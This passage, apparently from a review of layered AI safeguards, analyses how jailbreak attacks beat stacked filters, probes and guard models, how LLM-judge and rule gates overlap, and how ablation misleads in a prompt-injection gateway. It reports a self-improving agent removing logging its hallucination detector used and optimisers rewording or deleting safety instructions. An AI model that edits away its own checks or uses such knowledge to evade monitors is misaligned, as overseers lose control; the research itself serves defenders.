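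The revision also adds a control, in which the researchers ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which requests succeeded each time. The average correlation between runs was 0.620. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The highest is only 0.026 above the control's average, and the control's three estimates differ by up to 0.094. The researchers therefore couldn't distinguish any of these pairs from two runs of the same attack on an unprotected model.

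On Vicuna, most of the correlation comes from differences in difficulty between requests. The model produces some kinds of harmful content easily and others hardly ever, whichever safeguard is in place. Eckhardt and Lee described the same kind of shared difficulty in software. Holding each request's difficulty constant reduced the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.171, so difficulty accounts for 71% of it. On Llama-2, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation, so the share depends on the model.

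The safeguards still miss the same requests far more often than independent ones would. The cause doesn't affect how much gets through today, but it matters to a developer considering replacing one safeguard with a different kind. A replacement with a different design could help if two layers share a flaw. If the problem is that the model produces some content too easily, retraining it would probably help more than changing the filter.

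### Same request, same prompt, whole stack

Those correlations concern requests, and the prompt could differ between safeguards. The researchers therefore also gave every safeguard the same 800 prompts.

One of the filters and the early probe blocked none of the 800 prompts, and their misses had a correlation of 1.000. Both safeguards left the model's answers unchanged, and each had the same correlation with the unprotected model, so the result isn't evidence of a shared blind spot. The other filter blocked seven prompts and the other probe 30, while the guard model blocked 786. The researchers could tell that four of the seven layers had almost no effect only because they had scored the unprotected model on the same prompts.

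A layer can block many prompts and still add little protection. On Llama-2, the probe halfway through the network blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its results had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed without it. An operator who judges an old layer by the number of requests it blocks could easily overestimate how much protection it adds.

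With all seven layers, the attack on Vicuna succeeded for 2% of requests, against 3% for the guard model alone, a difference too small to be meaningful. The researchers therefore also attacked a six-layer stack without the guard model, and succeeded for 57% of requests. Separate attacks on the six layers had beaten all of them for only 47% of requests, which would have been the predicted success rate for the stack. The strongest of the six let through 65% by itself, so stacking reduced the success rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18. In four two-layer stacks, the second layer didn't reduce the attack's success.

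Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the shortfall to interactions between layers and to an attacker who adapts to the whole stack. Chance failures in the search probably explain some of it too. The two probes together let through 75% of requests, about the same as the 74% with no safeguard, while separate tests predicted 67%. Neither probe blocked much. The prediction was lower because each search failed on some requests by chance, and a request counted as getting through only if both searches succeeded. Separate tests can therefore make a stack look safer than it is even when the layers don't interact.

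### A second attack changes the ranking

Under the first attack, the guard model looked indispensable and most of the other layers looked like clutter. Then the researchers tried a second automated attack, in which a language model rewrites each request after reading the reply. It had about a thirtieth as many attempts. The results for Vicuna were:

| Safeguard running alone | First attack succeeds | Second attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
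|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Reminder to refuse | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Probe, halfway | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Probe, early | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |

With so few attempts, the second attack did worse than the first against everything except the guard model. That model let through 3% under the first attack and 19% under the second, which tended to produce requests that the guard classified as harmless. The reminder to refuse, which had made no difference before, now let through the least.

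Comparing the guard's 19% with the unprotected model's 22% is somewhat unfair to the guard, because the searches against safeguards started from prompts that already worked on the unprotected model and then continued, so they had more chances. Those extra chances do not as easily explain the change in ranking. Engineers who had seen only the first attack would have kept the guard and retired the reminder, losing the best single defence against the second attack. To find out whether the reminder stops the particular prompts that get past the guard, they would have to test both on those prompts.

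### Refusals that no single layer causes

The researchers also gave the safeguards 100 harmless prompts. When the seven layers were tested one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one layer. The assembled stack refused 83.

The layers' false refusals overlapped, which should have kept the total below the 81 expected if the layers had refused independently. But the assembled stack also refused 23 prompts that no layer refused alone, which cancelled the whole benefit of the overlap. The reminder and the aggregator change what the model generates, which affects the activations that the probes read. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, the stack refused all but two.

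Removing the guard model lowered the false refusal rate only from 83% to 82% but raised the first attack's success rate from 2% to 57%. Keeping only the guard would have given a false refusal rate of 3% and an attack success rate of 26%. An engineer who ranked the layers by how many harmless prompts each refuses on its own would have put the guard among the worst, level with a probe that provided almost no protection.

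Some of the refusals came from thresholds that didn't suit the test. The researchers had set the filters and probes to flag about 1% of prompts in a general collection of harmless instructions, but at that setting the probe halfway through the network blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts, which resemble its harmful ones. A rate measured on one collection may be far off on another, so a developer who wants a new layer to refuse no more than the old one has to compare the two on the same current traffic.

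Alotaibi and colleagues tested only single prompts to two small models, and they make no claim about frontier systems. The safeguards in the study are much cruder than those around Astra or Claude, and no company would release a chat model that refuses four in five harmless requests. Their method also works poorly on strong safeguards, because layers that rarely fail leave too few failures to compare. They cite *STACK* (2026), in which McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues study attacks on whole safeguard pipelines.

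### Rules and judges for an agent's actions

Yang tested five gates that check an agent's proposed actions, such as a command that deletes a database. The test set has 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate is a rule layer with 174 text patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges: Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and a model recorded as GPT-5.5. No attacker adapted to the gates. Because the gates don't alter the actions they check, Yang could work out what any combination of gates would let through by comparing their recorded verdicts.

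To express how much protection a combination gives, Yang converts its joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". If n independent layers each have a miss rate of g, together they let through gⁿ of the harmful cases. Solving for n gives:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the real layers' miss rates. For two layers, that is the square root of their product.

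Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same action about 1.1% of the time, but both missed 29 actions, or 5.2%. The pair was therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent judges with a 10.5% miss rate, since ln(0.052)/ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of a layer.

The rule layer missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, slightly more than either judge. Paired with one of the judges, it left only seven joint misses, or 1.3%, and the pair was worth about 2.1 layers. That judge alone let through 59 dangerous actions, so retiring the rule layer from this pair would raise the number that got through from seven to 59. If the two judges were paired instead, retiring the second would roughly double the number, from 29 to 59.

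The same pattern held across the other pairs. Under a stricter definition of a miss, any two of the four judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer with any one judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. When Yang added a judge from another company, DeepSeek, its pairs with the other judges were still worth only about 1.3 layers. The rule layer seems to be independent of the judges because it matches text patterns, while they all interpret what an action would do.

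A stack can score high and still be unsafe. Two independent gates that each miss 90% of dangerous actions would count as two full layers but still let through 81%. The lowest possible score rises above one when the layers have unequal miss rates, so Yang reports that minimum beside each result. In the part of the test set covering cloud services and software infrastructure, the rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions.

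The rule layer's good results warrant caution. The layer comes from Yang's own software, and his project assembled the test cases. The developers had tuned the rules on 300 of those cases and patched gaps that another 630 exposed. On 558 risky commands from another team's benchmark, every gate missed most cases, and the pairs of rules and judges fell only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. A preplanned test also failed to establish that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Yang concludes only that he detected no correlation between them in the main test set.

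### Why better rules added nothing

The pack of extra rules mentioned earlier, which caught nothing that three judges had let through, was designed for cloud services. Yang measured its effect by taking each possible group of three judges, listing the dangerous actions that all three missed under the stricter definition, and counting how many of these the rule layer caught with and without the pack. Nearly all the actions that the pack newly caught involved cloud services and infrastructure, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

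A crude blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions when used by itself, but for each group of judges, it caught two or three dangerous actions that the group had let through.

The comparison favours the blocklist, though, because Yang tested it with only the judges, whereas the pack was added to a rule layer that already caught 17 to 28 of each group's misses. The blocklist might also have added nothing with that rule layer running. It is fairer to compare the original rule layer with a fourth judge, which caught between 0 and 13 of the same misses. At least for these cases, a developer choosing between an old set of rules and one more judge would have done better to keep the rules.

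### What counts as a miss, and which model answered

A gate in Yang's study can also refer an action to a human for review. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, more than any other gate. If referrals count as catches, it missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was the most accurate judge. Its miss rate rises to an unremarkable 9.8% if referrals count as misses, because nobody may be there to review them. Switching between these definitions reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The 10.5% and 13.4% figures above count referrals as catches. Because referrals depend on human reviewers, a company that cuts its review team could weaken several layers at once without changing any software.

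A judge's version can change without the operator deciding to change it. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was the model name recorded with each answer. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the dangerous actions in the cloud and infrastructure set, but only 32% of those in the set used to tune the rules. Without the recorded names, Yang could have mistaken a difference between models for a difference between kinds of action.

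He then repeated the tests with fixed model versions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95 in the main test. He had also changed how he delivered the tasks, but he attributes most of the difference to the version. The pattern of overlap barely changed. Under the stricter definition, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rule layer paired with a judge was worth 1.9 to 2.2. On this evidence, an operator who updates a judge should measure its miss rate again, but earlier findings about which kinds of layer complement each other may still hold.

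### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that similar layers share many misses, but neither could establish why. Yang estimates that difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among judges, depending on how he measures difficulty and defines a miss. He also notes that the correlations between his judges are similar to those of 0.30 to 0.75 in the first version of the study by Alotaibi and colleagues. The revised version of that study makes this similarity less informative, because repeated attacks on an unprotected model produced a correlation of 0.62.

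In each study, the misses of some pairs of layers had correlations near zero, but for different reasons. Yang's rule layer and judges each missed roughly a tenth of the dangerous actions, but mostly different ones. The guard model around Vicuna missed so little under the first attack that its misses could hardly overlap with another layer's. Only Yang's result suggests that the two layers complement each other.

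The studies differ most on lightweight text filters. Yang's rules were among his most useful layers. The likelihood filter around Vicuna blocked every prompt from an older style of attack but none of the 100 prompts that the adaptive search produced. The two filters look for different things, but the adaptive attacker probably explains much of the contrast. Yang acknowledges that someone who knows the rules can write a dangerous action that none of them matches. His results are a good reason to keep a rule layer if the main worry is an agent's careless mistakes, but a much weaker one if it is an attacker who has studied the rules.

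### When one defence undermines another

A new defence can also create a weakness elsewhere. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) surveys such side effects in machine learning. One example is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered inputs so that small changes won't fool it. This training can make it easier for an outsider to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, because it widens the difference between how the model behaves on examples it has seen and on new ones.

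They suggest that many side effects come from overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data, and from memorising individual records. A defence that changes either may also raise or lower the model's exposure to unrelated risks. They used this idea to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, and report that their experiments confirmed both.

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, turned to the question of which defences work together. A simple rule that some developers might follow is to combine two defences only if they act at different stages, such as preparing the data, training the model or handling its outputs. The authors propose a more careful procedure, Def\Con, which looks for two causes of conflict:

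- If both defences act at the same stage, the later one may overwrite the earlier one. Def\Con predicts a conflict if the later defence changes the whole model or dataset, and no conflict if it changes only particular records or outputs.
- If they act at different stages, the earlier defence may depend on a weakness that the later one removes. Some developers hide a backdoor in a model as a watermark, so that they can prove it is theirs if someone copies it. Adversarial training suppresses backdoors, so it can erase the watermark.

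The authors first compared the two methods on eight combinations with known results. Def\Con classified seven correctly and the simple rule four. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting combinations, was 90% for Def\Con and 40% for the simple rule, which missed all three conflicts. This test is weaker than it looks, because the authors had used earlier research to refine Def\Con. They then ran experiments on 30 previously untested combinations, where Def\Con's balanced accuracy was 86% and the simple rule's was 36%.

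Most of the cases in both papers predate language-model stacks, and the tests of Def\Con used classifiers for small images of clothing and faces. The idea of overwriting applies most directly to layers inside a model, such as probes, which may stop working properly when the developer retrains the model. Def\Con would be less useful for predicting the extra refusals around Vicuna, because it checks whether each defence still works but doesn't measure whether the model remains useful.

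The aggregator in the study by Alotaibi and colleagues may have interfered with one of the language models it protected. Given the same prompts, it cut the first attack's success on Vicuna from 76% to 54%. But on Llama-2, a search against the aggregator found prompts that succeeded 42% of the time with no safeguard and 53% with the aggregator running. The increase could be due to chance, since the test used only 100 requests, and the aggregator made almost no difference on another set of prompts. Interference is still plausible because the aggregator relies on small alterations to spoil an attack, so that most copies of a harmful prompt lead to a refusal. If the alterations disrupt the model's refusals instead, most copies get a harmful answer and the aggregator returns one of them. A developer who carries an old layer over to a new model can check for this by running the same prompts with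 the layer on and off.

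## Experiments on removing a safeguard

Ablation means switching off one layer and measuring what changes. The result depends on which other layers are running and on what happens to the cases the missing layer used to handle, so it may not be enough to decide whether an old layer is worth keeping.

### Credit depends on what is already running

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, tested guards for AI agents that search the web and write reports. Their system, DeepResearchGuard, checks the user's request, the research plan, the sources and the finished report. They started without guards and switched on one at a time, always in that order, while OpenAI's o4-mini did the research:

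| Guards running | Defence success rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4% | 13.7% |
| Request | 45.1% | 6.4% |
| Request, plan | 48.4% | 6.5% |
| Request, plan, sources | 50.1% | 6.8% |
| All four | 53.7% | 6.5% |

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, adding the request guard raised defence success by 12.7 points, while adding the report guard raised it by only 3.6. But the request guard was added first, with no other guards running, whereas the report guard could only stop attacks that the other three had missed. Huang and colleagues did not report a run of the full set without the request guard, so their results don't show how much defence success would fall if it were retired. If the later guards catch some of the same attacks, the drop would be smaller than 12.7 points.

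False refusals fell by more than half when the first guard was turned on. DeepResearchGuard can rewrite a doubtful request and pass it on, and o4-mini probably refuses fewer of the rewritten requests. The guard can also block requests, but blocking alone should never reduce false refusals.

The researchers then replaced o4-mini with GPT-5 as the model behind the guards, which raised defence success to 62.5%. This gain was about as large as the combined gain from the plan, source and report guards. A developer with a limited budget might therefore do as well by improving the existing guards as by adding more.

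*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested all eight combinations of three safety layers, so its results show the effect of removing each one. The system protects groups of AI agents that work together. An agent guard uses a language model to look for injected instructions and unwarranted actions inside each agent. Structural checks, written in ordinary code, control which agents may contact each other and in what format. A semantic check uses a language model to judge whether a message suits the agent's role. Across six benchmarks, attacks on agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded 27.1% of the time with no layers and 4.8% with all three.

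| Layer | Fall in attack success when added to nothing | Rise when removed from the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Agent guard | 19.3 points | 17.2 points |
| Semantic check | 5.4 points | 2.9 points |
| Structural checks | 0.7 points | 0.3 points |

The semantic check contributes about half as much in the full set as it does alone, as we would expect if it catches many of the same attacks as the agent guard. Alotaibi and Ahmed investigated why layers overlap. The structural checks make so little difference that chance could explain it.

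The effect of removing a safeguard varies more between benchmarks than the averages show. On AgentLeak, which tests for leaks of private information, the agent guard alone cut successful attacks from 23.1% to 10.2%, but the rate was 5.0% with all three layers and stayed there when the agent guard was removed. On OverThink, where attackers plant decoy problems to make a model waste computation on reasoning, removing the agent guard raised attack success from zero to 34.8%. OverThink supplies about a third of all the attacks in the test, which largely explains why the agent guard looks indispensable overall. A company concerned only about leaks could take the AgentLeak results as a reason to retire it.

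### What "off" means in a cascade

Switching a layer off is harder to define in a cascade, because the developer also has to decide what happens to the cases that layer used to receive. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş, 2026) shows how much this decision matters in BARBICAN, a gateway that inspects what passes between an AI agent and its tools and tries to block malicious instructions. The researchers' own group built BARBICAN, which gave them access to every internal decision but also let them choose which tests to run, so they reported every run and released the records.

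BARBICAN's early layers handle the clear cases and send borderline ones to a classifier called the arbitrator. The gateway blocks inputs that the arbitrator labels "malicious" and releases those it labels "benign" only if they also pass a further rule. By default, the gateway blocks anything still unresolved.

The researchers ran 25,000 prompts, half of them malicious, through the gateway. About 7,450 reached the arbitrator. They then compared four kinds of change:

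- Deletion switches the arbitrator off.
- Substitution leaves it in place but replaces its answers with a constant, either always "malicious" or always "benign".
- Repair fixes a fault in it.
- Transplant puts a different classifier in its position.

The effect of deleting the arbitrator depended on how its inputs were then handled. When the researchers treated them as allowed, 674 of the gateway's decisions changed, nearly all for the worse. When they left the inputs unresolved, 135 changed. Under BARBICAN's own fallback for a missing arbitrator, which treats every input as malicious, only 12 changed. An ordinary ablation table would list one of these numbers as the arbitrator's contribution, probably with no note of how the inputs were handled.

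Substituting a fixed answer for the arbitrator's leaves the routing and release rules unchanged, so it isolates the effect of the answers. Fixing the answer at "malicious" changed 12 decisions, all for the better, and fixing it at "benign" changed 140, all for the worse. The outcome therefore depends on the arbitrator's answer for 152 inputs in total. Deletion produced the larger figure of 674 because it removed the inputs from review, so the rule that blocks unresolved cases no longer applied to them.

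In BARBICAN, an extreme case, 97% of the inputs reaching the arbitrator were malicious. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also simulated a cascade of public classifiers in which the figure was 48%. In that cascade, the arbitrator made 972 more correct decisions than always answering "malicious" would have, and deletion and substitution gave results of similar size. Deletion experiments are most misleading when the earlier layers have already done nearly all the sorting, or when few of the arbitrator's "benign" answers can take effect.

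In a review of 19 layered defences against malicious instructions, researchers had measured components' contributions in 16 by removing or isolating them. None of the studies replaced a component with a constant answer, and only one explained what happened to a deleted layer's inputs.

### Why a far better classifier barely helped

The arbitrator was faulty because a wrong setting in the software that splits text into pieces inserted unknown-word markers between the words. This turned one 29-piece input into 51 pieces. The faulty arbitrator's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, was 0.39, while guessing gives 0.5. Fixing the setting raised the AUC to 0.86.

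The repair made the gateway slightly worse, with 48 correct decisions lost and seven gained. The repaired arbitrator answered "benign" about twice as often, but nearly everything it received was an attack, so 93% of those answers were wrong and more attacks got through.

A general limit explains this. Let A be the set of inputs that a "benign" answer from the arbitrator can release. If the gateway handles each input separately, any two versions of the arbitrator can produce different outcomes only for inputs in A. A better version can improve on always answering "malicious" by at most the number of harmless inputs in A, since those are the only ones it could correctly release.

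In BARBICAN, the arbitrator's answer could change the outcome for 152 inputs (the set A), and none of them was harmless. The arbitrator also received 237 harmless prompts, but the release rule kept them all blocked whatever it answered. Even a perfect classifier could therefore have done no better than blocking every input that reached the arbitrator.

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 separated attacks from harmless prompts far better than the original arbitrator, with an AUC of 0.92 on the inputs that reached it. When it replaced the arbitrator, it changed 16 decisions. It correctly identified 202 harmless prompts, but the gateway released none of them. In an earlier layer, which helps decide what the arbitrator receives, it changed 1,015 decisions and lowered both the miss rate and the false refusal rate. Using it in both places raised the miss rate above its original level.

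A change to one layer can also make another irrelevant, as happened in BARBICAN. An older version kept a memory of known attacks that included entries from the test prompts, and the arbitrator could have released 3,309 harmless inputs. After the developers cleaned the memory, the gateway's false refusal rate fell from 65% to 4%, and the number of harmless inputs the arbitrator could release fell to zero. The arbitrator still kept running and using computation.

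In a further test on a separate set of prompts, the BARBICAN gateway caught 31% of attacks and refused 18% of harmless inputs, while Prompt Guard 2 alone caught 78% and refused 17%. On that evidence, replacing the whole gateway with one classifier would have been an improvement. The comparison shows that a stack with more layers can be weaker than a single good layer, though it covers only one system and one test set, and most of the 25,000 prompts in the main experiment came from the project's own generator.

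### Deletions that cause no visible harm

BARBICAN's arbitrator had little effect because of its position. A backup layer can also have little effect in a test because the layer it backs up is still working. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied what happens when software removes such layers automatically.

Some AI agents now improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions while the underlying model stays the same. A typical system proposes an edit, runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks, and keeps the edit if the new version does better. The rule for this choice is called an acceptance gate. One self-improving agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, removed the logging that its own hallucination detector relied on, according to So and colleagues.

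They built most of their first experiment on AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out errands by writing code. The agent keeps notes of login details for several users. In some tasks, which I'll call trap tasks, the note for the app it needs contains somebody else's working password. Four written safeguards discourage the agent from using it:

- AUTH labels every note with its owner's name.
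- VERIFY tells the agent to use a noted password only if it matches the requester's own.
- PROFILE tells it to check, after logging in, that it has reached the right account.
- CAUTION tells it to use only the requester's login details.

The researchers measured how often the agent misused a login under each of the 16 combinations of these safeguards. They called a combination protected if the agent misused a login in at most 5% of trap tasks. The margin of a protected combination is the smallest number of its safeguards that would have to be removed to leave it unprotected.

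With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the study's main model, either AUTH or VERIFY alone is enough to protect the agent. PROFILE and CAUTION together are not quite enough, as misuse still occurs in 5.8% of trap tasks. The full set therefore has a margin of two, because the agent becomes unprotected only when both AUTH and VERIFY are deleted. A deletion is masked if the agent is protected both before and after it.

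In one run, masked deletions accumulated until only one of the four safeguards was left. The gate accepted an edit if the new version solved more tasks in a batch of 40 and caused no new harm on the batch's roughly four trap tasks. At each step, the experimenters' program proposed deleting one safeguard chosen at random. The gate accepted the deletion of PROFILE, then AUTH, then CAUTION. The program then proposed deleting VERIFY, the last safeguard, five times in a row, and the gate refused each time.

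The researchers later ran each of these combinations 40 times on new trap tasks, first with DeepSeek and then with Qwen3-30B, a weaker open model:

| Safeguards left | Margin under DeepSeek | Misuse under DeepSeek | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| AUTH, VERIFY, CAUTION | 2 | 0% | 2.5% |
| VERIFY, CAUTION | 1 | 0% | 35% |
| VERIFY | 1 | 2.5% | 57.5% |
| None | 0 | 47.5% | 60% |

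After three deletions, misuse occurred in only one of 40 runs with DeepSeek, but the same instructions led to misuse in 23 of 40 runs with Qwen3-30B, almost as often as with no safeguards.

The jump came mainly from removing AUTH, the safeguard Qwen3-30B relied on most. Across all the final versions tested with that model, misuse occurred in two of 200 runs when AUTH and at least one other safeguard remained, nine of 40 when only AUTH remained, and 89 of 200 when AUTH was gone. Margin counts deletions under one model, so it can't show which safeguard another model will need.

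The 57.5% figure comes from Qwen3-30B, which solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few companies would choose it for this work. With two stronger models, the version with only VERIFY led to misuse in 5% of runs (GPT-6 Luna) and 0% of runs (GPT-6.1 Sol). The danger is greatest for an operator who writes instructions for a capable model and later reuses them on a cheaper one without retesting them. This is the situation So and colleagues tested, but they did not estimate how often it occurs.

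### Luck, cost and the size of the test

The gates failed to detect lost safeguards partly because each batch contained little evidence. Masked deletions in AppWorld caused new harm in about 1.6% of trap tasks. With four such tasks in a batch, the chance of seeing any new harm is 1 − 0.984⁴, or about 6%.

The decision therefore depended mostly on scores on ordinary tasks. A greedy gate accepts any edited version that solves at least one more task than the old one. In AppWorld with DeepSeek, greedy gates accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. Five of six greedy runs ended unprotected, and four of those had no safeguards left. Most of the apparent improvements were luck. The researchers estimated that a greedy gate would accept about 36% of edits that changed nothing. The final greedy versions solved 36% of new tasks, compared with 40% for the original instructions.

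A stricter gate used the exact McNemar test, which considers only the tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't. If the new version alone solves five tasks and the old version alone solves none, the probability of a result that lopsided by chance is 1 in 2⁵, or about 3%, and the edit passes. With four tasks to none, the probability is about 6%, and the edit fails. Gates with this test accepted 4% of the proposed deletions in AppWorld, and none of the six runs ended unprotected. But the test also rejects most small improvements. An edit that really raised success by 7.5 points would pass 8% of the time, compared with 96% with the greedy gate.

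The statistical test gives much less protection when a safeguard makes the agent worse at its job. So and colleagues showed this in OpsSim, a simulated service in which an agent clears out old cache and lock entries and must avoid deleting ones still in use. One safeguard, CONFIRM, is an instruction to ask the owner before deleting an entry. When the agent had only three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting CONFIRM produced a real and obvious gain, so the deletion passed the test. Across two sets of runs, seven of the 12 runs ended unprotected.

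The researchers next gave the agent four steps, so that using the safeguards no longer made it fail ordinary tasks. They then had some owners never reply, which let them control how many ordinary tasks the agent failed because it used CONFIRM. When that share was 15%, all six runs with batches of 20 stayed protected and all six with batches of 40 lost protection.

A rough calculation shows why the larger batch did worse. About nine in ten tasks in a batch are ordinary. If CONFIRM makes the agent fail 15% of them, deleting it should win about three tasks in a batch of 20, which is too few to pass the test, but five or six in a batch of 40, which is often enough. More generally, if a deletion raises average success by g, and the difference between the two versions has standard deviation σ from task to task, the strength of the evidence across n tasks is:

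z = g·√n / σ

A batch four times as large can therefore detect a gain about half as big. The extra tasks let the gate measure the gain from removing the safeguard more precisely, but they add very little information about what the safeguard prevents, because few of them are trap tasks and the remaining safeguards handle those.

A simulation completed before the runs predicted that protection would break down at a cost of about 20% for batches of 20, 9% for batches of 40 and 3% for batches of 120. In the runs, protection also broke down at a lower cost when batches were larger. The result for batches of 120 is less certain because they drew repeatedly from only 60 ordinary tasks, and counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances.

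### Weakening a rule without deleting it

In 18 runs, the researchers let DeepSeek rewrite the AppWorld instructions freely and asked it to make them less work to follow. It rarely deleted a whole safeguard. More often, it reworded one so that the check ran less frequently, which this report calls displacement. One rewrite required the agent to check the account after logging in only if it had used a note and was unsure who owned it. When the PROFILE rule was the only safeguard, misuse occurred in 38% of trap tasks with the original wording and 63% with the rewritten wording.

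Gates accepted ten edits to safety text in these runs and a closely related set, and seven of the ten relaxed a check. The ten edits improved success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so the loosened rules brought a real benefit, and accepting the edits was justified on success alone.

GEPA, an existing optimiser that improves prompts automatically, weakened the protection by adding text. In all three GEPA runs by So and colleagues, it kept the rules about login details word for word, but in two it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored details whenever needed. DeepSeek still followed the old rules. With Qwen3-30B, the two rewritten versions led to misuse in two and five of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original. These numbers are small and come from only three GEPA runs, but they show that checking whether the old rules are still present isn't enough.

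### Planted deletions and failed predictions

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules, not counting GEPA. In 393 of them, the experimenters' program proposed deleting a complete safeguard at every step. The result that five in six were unprotected therefore shows what a greedy gate accepts when it is repeatedly offered deletions. It doesn't measure how often developers remove safeguards, and people may remove a control less readily than a program does. When DeepSeek was free to write its own edits to cut cost, gates accepted edits that weakened AUTH or VERIFY in about 3% of steps.

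The safeguards were also all written instructions, and the study covered two simulated environments with one type of harm in each. A classifier outside the model doesn't depend on the model following instructions, so changing the model might affect the classifier less.

In some other tests, the written rules seemed to have no effect even while they were in place. When the researchers removed a simulated shop assistant's instructions to confirm changes with the customer, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. A developer could reasonably consider such a rule unnecessary while using that model, but need it again after switching to one that doesn't ask.

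Before each round of experiments, the researchers recorded their predictions. Of the 177 predictions, 113 held, 49 failed, nine held in part and six could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind their main claims, only seven fully met the prediction. In three others the result was in the predicted direction but weaker than expected, and in two it was stronger. In the remaining two, gates that check for harm protected the agent less than predicted.

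One of those two failures shows that a small safety check can miss the deletion of a safeguard. The researchers removed all redundancy from OpsSim, so that only one safeguard blocked each type of trap. The gate checked every trap task in its batch, and they expected it to keep all six runs protected, but five became unprotected. Each batch had only about four trap tasks, so it often contained no example of the type of harm that the deleted safeguard prevented. A fixed check of 120 trap runs caught every such deletion.

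They had also predicted that deletions in AppWorld would pass because the deletions truly improved the agent. That failed to replicate, and only afterwards did they attribute the passes to luck. This explanation fits the data well, but it is less secure than the prediction about batch size, which they made in advance.

### Tests to run before retiring a layer

So and colleagues compared several ways of preserving backup safeguards. These are the results for AppWorld, with six runs for each rule:

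| Rule for accepting an edit | Runs ending unprotected | Average margin left | Misuse under Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Greedy, no new harm in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, no new harm in 120 trap runs | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, protected after losing any one safeguard | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Statistical test | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

With the 120-run check, every run stayed protected under DeepSeek, but removing a single safeguard could make five of the six final versions fail. Testing the removal of each safeguard in turn is a better check on backups. If a version stays protected whichever safeguard it loses, its margin is at least two. The average in the table is below two because the researchers used only 30 trap runs for each removal, and a version with a true harm rate of 10% passes such a check 18% of the time.

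The statistical test did best in AppWorld, where the safeguards reduced task performance only slightly. In the three-step version of OpsSim, where they reduced it a lot, the test left four of six runs unprotected in the same comparison. Testing the removal of each safeguard individually kept all six runs protected, but the final versions scored 35 points lower on ordinary tasks than the greedy ones. Making only CONFIRM uneditable also protected all six and lowered the score by only five points. This worked because the researchers already knew that CONFIRM was the safeguard that mattered.

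Freezing all the safety text worked well in AppWorld too. In four runs with free rewriting, the final versions caused no harm under DeepSeek and led to misuse in about 2% of runs under Qwen3-30B. They solved more ordinary tasks than any other group of freely rewritten versions. However, one of them added a tip outside the frozen text that discouraged extra account checks. Testing removals of a single safeguard can also miss changes that weaken safety, and it let weaker wording of VERIFY through in all three runs with free rewriting.

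A developer deciding whether to retire a classifier or a rule from a deployed stack could combine these methods with substitution:

1. Measure what reaches the layer and how much of it is harmful. Then run the stack with the layer's answer fixed at "harmful" and again at "harmless". If neither changes much, check whether a rule elsewhere is ignoring its answers before deciding that the layer is useless.
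2. Decide what will happen to the layer's inputs after it goes, and test that exact arrangement. Sending them to the next layer, allowing them and blocking them are different systems.
3. Remove the layer, then remove each remaining layer in turn. For a stack of six, that means testing the five that remain together and then five sets of four.
4. Repeat the tests on every model that the stack will guard, including any cheaper model that takes over when demand is high.

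Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned the fixed-answer test into an automatic check that developers can run whenever they change their software. In their simulated cascade, the check detected all 42 cases in which a release rule blocked everything, while a comparison of overall results detected 20. Measuring the classifier's accuracy detected none, because the classifier hadn't changed. However, measuring accuracy was better for finding faults in the classifier itself, so a developer would need both that measurement and the automatic check.

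The number of test cases matters as much as the choice of test. If a system causes no harm in 30 independent trials after a safeguard is removed, its true harm rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials, all without harm. A developer would need about 700 trials of each version to tell a harm rate of 0.8% from one of 2.5%, according to calculations by So and colleagues. A team that tests a removal on a few dozen harmful prompts can rule out a very high harm rate, but it can't tell whether the old layer was still stopping one attack in 50.

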